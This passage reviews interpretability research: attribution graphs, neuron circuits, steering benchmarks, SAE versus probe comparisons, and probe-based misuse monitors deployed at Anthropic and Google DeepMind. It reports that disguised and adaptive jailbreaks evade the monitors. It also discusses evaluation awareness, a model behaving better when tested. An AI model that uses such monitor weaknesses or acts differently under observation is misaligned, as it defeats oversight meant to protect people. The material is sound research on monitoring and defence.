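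The method can also find mechanisms that researchers weren't looking for. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Replacing those features with ones for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when done at the line break. A probe could also have detected a planned rhyme there, but only if someone had suspected it and trained the probe on that token. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they tried.

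### Computing and labour

All this requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

These estimates correspond to roughly six operations per transcoder parameter for every training token. With as many features and tokens as in the 9-billion-parameter case, a model shaped like Llama 2 70B would need about 17,000 hours. With 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, as for Haiku, it would need more than 500,000 hours, roughly the computation used to train Llama 2 70B. It would need this much because every feature has a separate output vector for each later layer, which means about 10 trillion parameters in an 80-layer model.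 Separate transcoders for each layer would need about a twentieth of the computation for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well with the same total computation, because they need fewer features.

The compute required therefore explains the rarity of feature circuits in large models much better than it explains the rarity of ranked heads, which need only a few passes. The transcoder has to be trained only once per model, and anyone who has it can then trace as many prompts as they like.

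Labour was the main obstacle in the Chinchilla study, but attribution graphs made it less of a problem for individual prompts. When the method works, an experienced person can often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, though testing that understanding can take longer. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. At two hours each, a hundred prompts would take a person five working weeks, and perhaps 75 of them would yield little.

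### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is attention, because the graph shows what information a head moves between tokens but not why the head attended to the token it read from. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features active just after the label "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had studied a closely related step in Chinchilla by analysing the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads. The older method gives more information on this kind of question. Ameisen and colleagues also concede that their graphs cannot explain the attention of induction heads, which earlier work could. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention.

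Error nodes can also cut off a trace, since they have no inputs. When researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but not what had activated those features.

A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features that lead the model to say it can't answer a question. To find out why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know about the suppressed features and add them to the graph. The researcher can find them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, such as Michael Batkin.

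Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to the trace of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features.

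Labels are another source of error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of informal results, describes two features of a cross-layer transcoder that both seemed to represent the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other, which turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for colours, had no effect on the answer. The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. The passages that activate a feature most are the usual basis for its label, but they were a weak guide to what it does. Given only those passages, Opus scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features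 it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

The replacement model may also work differently from the original. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse in this respect, although they reconstructed activations better.

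Addition may be an example of such a difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The graphs instead contain features for particular combinations of digits. As Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain, training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry, so the transcoder may break a smooth curve into separate pieces. A graph can then predict the right answers while misrepresenting how the model computes them.

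### Replications and open tools

Other groups reproduced the main results on small models. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. It predicted the right token 59 per cent of the time. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a version of a task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced the circuit for this task by hand in 2023 and found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year.

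The transcoder's features looked different. One of the most influential promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14 and promoted numbers from 10 to about 30. Both help on the chosen prompt, but neither computes "greater than" in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the features are probably narrow because training rewards sparsity. The replication therefore supports the claim that transcoders find relevant features, but it leaves doubt about whether they divide the computation as the model does.

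Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a free library for building and testing attribution graphs. They used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original values. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer, at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The website Neuronpedia lets people make such graphs without writing code, and users had generated more than 7,000 by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported on the field.

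In November 2025, the largest model with ready-made transcoders for the library was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a fifth the size of Llama 2 70B. Each of its transcoders covered a single layer. The library had cross-layer transcoders only for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs, though not dramatically better. With these transcoders, outside researchers could trace features only in models much smaller than those on which other groups had used probes and function vectors two years earlier.

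### Circuits made of neurons

Replacement models rest on the belief that neurons make poor units for a circuit. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argued that earlier comparisons were flawed because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline, rather than the activations of its neurons. The layer computes these activations with a non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to give individual neurons distinct roles. It then multiplies the activations by a matrix to get the output that it adds to the residual stream. This mixes the neurons together, so a single entry of the output has no special meaning.

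They compared the options on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like does". As for GPT-2 small, $F(C)$ and $F(M)$ are the score differences for the circuit alone and for the whole model, here between the right and wrong verb forms. $F(\varnothing)$ is the difference when every unit has its average value. Faithfulness is then

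$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

A better way of choosing the neurons closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, with ten backward passes per example, then switched to RelP, which takes one backward pass and treats non-linear steps as fixed multiplications. For example, Llama's neurons use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient, 1.09, gives 2.18, which is more than the whole output. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.88, so the product is 1.76 and the credit assigned equals the output. With RelP, about 200 neurons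 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. When the researchers set those neurons to their averages instead, the model lost nearly all of its ability to choose the verb.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model, without a transcoder. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, capital cities in general and "Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

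### Whether replacement models were necessary

For these two tasks, finding a small circuit that works did not require a trained replacement model. Because the neuron method uses the model's own units, it requires no such training and has no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues had expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights. Transcoders did better in their comparison, but Ameisen and colleagues had selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that the fair test, which nobody had reported, would have been to run the same tracing method with neurons in place of features.

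The neuron results are less conclusive about readability. The "Dallas" group included a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "Austin" group included one that responds to words ending in "un". The researchers relied on a language model's description of each neuron, and they removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because it took about 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness on the verb task. Their main comparison used sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as cross-layer transcoders in the same model.

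Replacement models were not fully sufficient either, because many prompts yielded no insight. Using neurons as the units does not solve the problem of attention, because RelP also freezes the attention patterns. A graph of neurons would therefore have the same gap for the question about the Second World War.

If neurons are good enough, the lack of transcoders may not have been what held back circuit analysis of large models in 2023. Bansal and colleagues had already used gradients to score the heads of a 66-billion-parameter model, and the same calculation works for neurons. However, researchers did not yet have RelP (2025), which makes the list of neurons more accurate, or the descriptions of Llama's neurons (2024), which make it quick to read. Arora and colleagues expect their method to be practical for large models because it does not load an autoencoder into memory, but the largest model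 they tested has 9 billion parameters.

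## Comparisons on the same task and use in AI laboratories

A feature from a sparse autoencoder can be a node in a circuit, but its activation can also serve as a probe and its output weights as a steering vector. This overlap let several groups in 2025 compare features with simpler methods on the same tasks, measuring how well each method detects a concept or steers a model towards it. None of the tasks required explaining how the model computes an answer, so the results concern dictionaries of features and do not show how well circuits work.

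### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the public label of a feature in an existing sparse autoencoder, and that feature was used to test the autoencoder on the concept. The other methods were trained on 144 short texts per concept, half written by GPT-4o-mini to contain the concept and half taken from Gemma's ordinary responses.

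The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the researchers gave Gemma everyday instructions and applied each method while it responded. A language model then rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

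These are the averages over both models and all layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
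| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Linear probes and differences of means detected concepts far better than the labelled features did. But a classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored nearly as well as the best of them. The texts probably mention their concepts openly enough to make the test easy, so a high detection score is weak evidence about what Gemma represents.

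The linear probe was among the best detectors, but its steering score was lower than the autoencoder's. This fits Marks and Tegmark's explanation of why the best direction for classifying can be the wrong one for steering. When the researchers used the labelled texts to choose a better autoencoder feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every kind of steering, and the gap was wider in the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while difference-of-means steering scored 0.24 in both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think that steering becomes more competitive in larger models.

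The low score for linear artificial tomography, the method of Zou and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues applied it to random pairs of activations from ordinary responses, without the template that Zou and colleagues had found important for accuracy.

The autoencoder's labels may also have been part of the problem. Language models write these labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore relabelled the features using user-tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, with tags such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature predicted each tag, discarded features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well on several forums as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it also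 improved with the simpler labels.

This is only a partial rebuttal, because the concepts differ from those in AxBench and the authors chose the features that matched them best. It shows that a dictionary contains some good steering vectors, but it may not contain one for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

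### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers had good reason to expect features to make better probes. A linear probe fits a weight to each of several thousand numbers, so with few examples it can easily learn chance patterns in the data. A probe that chooses among features, each standing for a concept, should be less prone to this error.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They mainly used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

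With so many autoencoders to choose from, one can beat the ordinary methods on a given task by luck. For each task, the researchers therefore picked the method that scored best on a validation set and measured only that method on test data. They did this with and without feature probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, a feature probe scored best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including feature probes slightly lowered the average test score.

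The feature probes did no better in harder conditions, where their advantage should have appeared. The researchers found no meaningful gain when they reduced the training data to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. They also flipped up to half the training labels and, in a separate test, altered the inputs, for instance by translating them. A validation set would be misleading in these two cases, so they compared a single feature probe directly with logistic regression. The probe gave no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on altered inputs.

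The failures on altered inputs occurred partly because some features had nothing to do with the task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the eight selected features included one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score on translated sentences by 0.024, but using fewer features lowered the score on a task about politicians. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes several early results that favoured autoencoders but disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

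Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They tested on different datasets with new jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

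Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmfulness.

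The features did help in one way, by showing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that removing them may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

This work, together with similar findings elsewhere, led the Google DeepMind team to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team also expected little from related techniques such as transcoders, though it had tested only autoencoders. Linear probes are designed for detection with labelled examples, and a test with fixed labels doesn't measure whether an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

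### Identifying what a model was fine-tuned on

An investigator who does not know what to look for has no labelled examples. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simply subtracting activations can be enough even then, at least for an artificial kind of model.

They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each of which other researchers or the team itself had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts about baking, some gave risky financial advice, and one had acquired a fondness for cats from nothing but lists of numbers. The team ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens:

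$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\bigr)$$

Here $j$ is the token position and $N$ is 10,000. They translated this vector into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model responded to ordinary requests. With the vector added, the model with a preference for cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a remark about "cozy cat coffee".

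GPT-5 then had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning from the words, the steered responses and the answers to up to five questions put to both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models, and of 82 per cent with no questions. Without the activation differences, it identified the general purpose of only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models with the differences and 1 per cent without them.

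A top-down method found something that nobody had specified in advance, although it needed the original model for comparison. It identified what the training was about but did not explain how the training had changed the model's computation. The study did not compare this method with circuit analysis.

Success also depends on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues think that a model trained on a single subject learns to represent that subject whatever the input. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the investigator's average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the purpose. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method would therefore be much less useful for auditing a commercial model, whose training covers many subjects.

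### Probes as monitors at Anthropic

The controlled comparisons used fairly small models, but in 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts of probes on their commercial models. Both companies wanted to detect people trying to misuse the models.

Anthropic first used separate language models to screen prompts and responses for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and caused it to refuse another 0.38 per cent of conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the added computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by running a linear probe before the separate classifier. The probe only takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. They estimate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes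 about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe must judge a response while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one may turn dangerous. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to be undecided about the shared opening. The researchers therefore gave the error at token $t$ the weight

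$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. If the opening scores −4 and the dangerous part scores 2, their weights are 0.002 and 0.998, so calling the opening harmless costs the probe almost nothing. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single odd token from raising the alarm. In tests on recorded attacks, both changes helped, and reading all layers worked better than reading a few.

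In the full system, the probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines the two scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. In the table, a serious weakness means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

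| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

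The version with the probe clearly saves computation. If the system in the first row used about as much as Anthropic's original one, the version with the probe adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could partly be luck. At the rate of the two systems in between, they would have found about two.

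Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier. The system's low compute use and low refusal rate removed two obstacles that Cunningham and colleagues say had limited use of the original system.

### Probes as monitors at Google DeepMind

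In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár had earlier worked on the Chinchilla circuit study. They found that a plain linear probe was inadequate for the task.

The difficulty was the length of the prompts, some of which contained whole collections of software and ran to about a million tokens. An ordinary probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose that an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 each and the other 900,000 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.999, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but a few of a million harmless tokens are likely to score highly by chance.

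The team's preferred probe passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then averages the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. In the table, the weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The disguised attacks are requests that another model worked into a story.

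| Monitor | Weighted error | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe using the highest scores (20 heads) | 38.14% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The researchers trained the preferred probe only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but cost 22 times as much. They state that one of their probes beat every language model they tried, but in their detailed results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did better than all the probes. The probes' advantage was that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

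As at Anthropic, the best arrangement used both, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Flash. This gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. Disguised attacks remained a problem, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Even so, the findings informed Google's decision to put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini.

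### Steering, circuits and the lead in use

These companies have used steering differently, for experiments on a model before release. One purpose is to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which could make it behave better in tests than in use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering did better than complex methods. Nanda is well informed, but he is judging a competitor's experiment from outside. His example doesn't contradict AxBench, where prompting did best, because a user can simply ask for a response about a bridge, whereas telling a model that it isn't being tested may only make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

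Probes were applied early to larger models than circuit analysis was, and this lead carried over into practical use, but the probes had to be modified. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered a map from one token at one layer with a simple regression. At Google DeepMind, the simplest probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, and Anthropic's probe needed all the layers and a special training method. Both companies also kept a language model as a second check.

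Both monitors need only a score that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, not an explanation of how the model would have produced a harmful answer. The companies could test that score against attacks without knowing what the probe had picked up. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed intermediate steps, such as the one from Dallas to Texas, which a score for "Austin" would not have revealed. They cannot replace a probe in a monitor, because a person has to interpret each graph and a monitor has to keep up with every token the model writes. Interpreting a graph is more reasonable for a single puzzling response that a company wants to understand before it decides what to do about the model.

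## The reasons researchers gave for their choice of method and model

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that let researchers at Anthropic read and change the activations of very large models from an ordinary notebook. On the day it was published in December 2021, the same team also published circuits from models with no more than two layers. They could have started with a large model but chose tiny ones, for reasons they stated at the time. Statements made before the end of 2023 are the best evidence of why researchers chose their methods and models. Later explanations are more useful for judging whether those choices were good, because researchers had learned a lot by then.

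### Exact understanding first

The strategy came from research on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one such network, InceptionV1, and made three claims that they called speculative: the network's features are directions that a person can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that a person can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in other networks.

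Olah and colleagues argued for studying small pieces of a network because an experiment can refute a claim about a few neurons and the weights between them, while it is hard to say anything about a whole network that is both precise and reliably true. Anyone who understands a circuit, they argued, should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. They had seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For one of these, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. They acknowledged that such claims cover far less than claims about a model's overall behaviour, but hoped that enough work on circuits would eventually explain that behaviour too.

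Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, which is much easier to justify if the findings carry over to other networks. Otherwise, they wrote, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The evidence in 2020 that findings carry over was that curve detectors and one other simple kind of detector had turned up in several image networks. They called this evidence anecdotal, so their strategy depended heavily on their least tested claim.

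Elhage and colleagues gave the same reason for starting with small language models. They wanted to find simple patterns in the simplest models and then look for those patterns in larger ones. They also left out the MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this omission a major weakness of their work.

Without MLP layers, a very small model allows an exact analysis. Once the attention patterns are fixed, everything else is linear, and the output is a sum of separate paths from the input tokens. In a one-layer model, one path bypasses the attention heads. It can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds another path, whose effects fit in a table showing how an earlier token changes the prediction. At every layer, a path either goes through one of the $H$ heads or bypasses them all,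 so a model with $L$ layers has

$$(H+1)^L$$

paths. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 paths for one layer and 169 for two. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small it makes about 23 trillion, and for 80 layers of 64 heads about $10^{145}$, even without MLP layers. A person can read every path only in a tiny model. In anything larger, researchers have to use patching or a similar method to find the few paths that matter.

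In February 2023, Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he would introduce the field by comparing it to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. A researcher with that aim has little reason to prefer a partial result in a huge model to a complete one in a small model. The Chinchilla study, which Nanda co-wrote, was an exception because it was meant to test whether the method still worked at 70 billion parameters.

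### Whether circuits recur in larger models

When circuit researchers adopted this strategy for language models, their best evidence that mechanisms recur was the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) later ran a broader test in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of models trained the same way at different sizes, with 154 versions of each saved during training. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only performance in larger ones, up to 12 billion.

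The researchers gave the models four tasks: choosing between two names, completing a date with a later year, picking the pronoun that goes with a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they scored the edges with a version of edge attribution patching and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

They examined the two-name task most closely. They traced the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model by path patching and found the main steps that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, from induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers. To see whether larger models do the same, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the possible effect at each step came from the expected heads:

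$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disabling every component that could act at that step}}$$

If disabling the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5 through the name movers, and disabling everything before the name movers lowers it by 2, the score is 75 per cent. Scores were generally above 50 per cent in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. Name movers appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

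The heads that carried out the steps were much less stable than the steps themselves. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model continued to do the task. This model's circuit also lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger ones. Heads that lower the score of names already in the text hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name. A researcher who understands the small circuit would therefore know what kinds of head to look for in the larger model, but would still have to find them.

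Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and number of circuit components was 0.9 for dates, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so only the result for dates is convincing on its own. The method may also have contributed to the growth. If it ranks edges less accurately in larger models, as Makou and colleagues' results suggest, it needs more edges to reach 80 per cent.

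These results are good evidence for the strategy of studying small models first on simple tasks. They are much weaker evidence for a model with 70 billion parameters, 25 times the size of the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues found circuits. Tigges and colleagues had to choose tasks that small models could do, and they warn that a harder task may allow a greater variety of solutions. The strategy could not help explain how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, because the smaller models in its family could not answer them.

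### The case against circuits in principle

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues objected to circuit analysis because it requires manual effort and because networks can lose whole layers without much harm. The Chinchilla team had reported the first problem three months earlier. Zou and colleagues based the second objection on evidence that networks with residual connections refine their representations gradually, which they considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

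If each of ten layers closes 20 per cent of the remaining gap between the residual stream and the right answer, together they close 89 per cent and any nine close 87 per cent, so losing one layer hardly matters. In a strict sequence, where one layer finds the repeated name and the next uses it to choose the other name, losing either layer would ruin the answer. Language models show some of both patterns, since GPT-2 small and OPT-66B performed well with some MLP layers removed but not with many removed.

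The weak point in the argument is the inference that circuits fail because refinement is gradual. Ten layers that each do part of the same job still form a circuit with ten similar nodes, and a cross-layer transcoder could merge them, as it did with the chain of Copenhagen features. Gradual refinement mainly makes a circuit harder to find, so the evidence supports a practical objection more than an objection in principle.

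Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a different argument, one of principle, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks had also co-written the paper by Zou and colleagues. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can only work with an explanation that fits in their heads, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out a lot, namely the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

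The argument is strong against the hope of summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but most circuit research tries to explain only one behaviour at a time. A million explanations of a kilobyte each would take up a gigabyte, a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. An investigator might need only one of them, even though nobody could remember them all. How much this helps depends on whether safety requires understanding everything a model might do or only what it did in a particular case.

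Hendrycks and Hiscott also question whether a model's reasoning consists of steps that people can grasp. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and compare with the model to see how well they fit. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku offer some evidence for each view. The step from Dallas to Texas is one that people can grasp, and changing it changed the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts.

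The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Even the best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, fits the model much better on some sentences than on others, and the description of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads worked less well when the labels changed. But the same objection applies to directions. A steering vector is a shorter summary than any circuit, and it can push individual answers the wrong way even when it works on average. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that people can control a model without explaining it. That is a good reason to use steering vectors for control, but it doesn't make them better explanations than circuits.

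They also judged the field by its record, listing the Chinchilla study among the disappointments and describing the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh, and their list leaves out the attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published about seven weeks earlier. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of practical benefits. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

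### Nanda's turn to simpler methods

In 2025, Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple, boring technique that works. The host, Robert Wiblin, said Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

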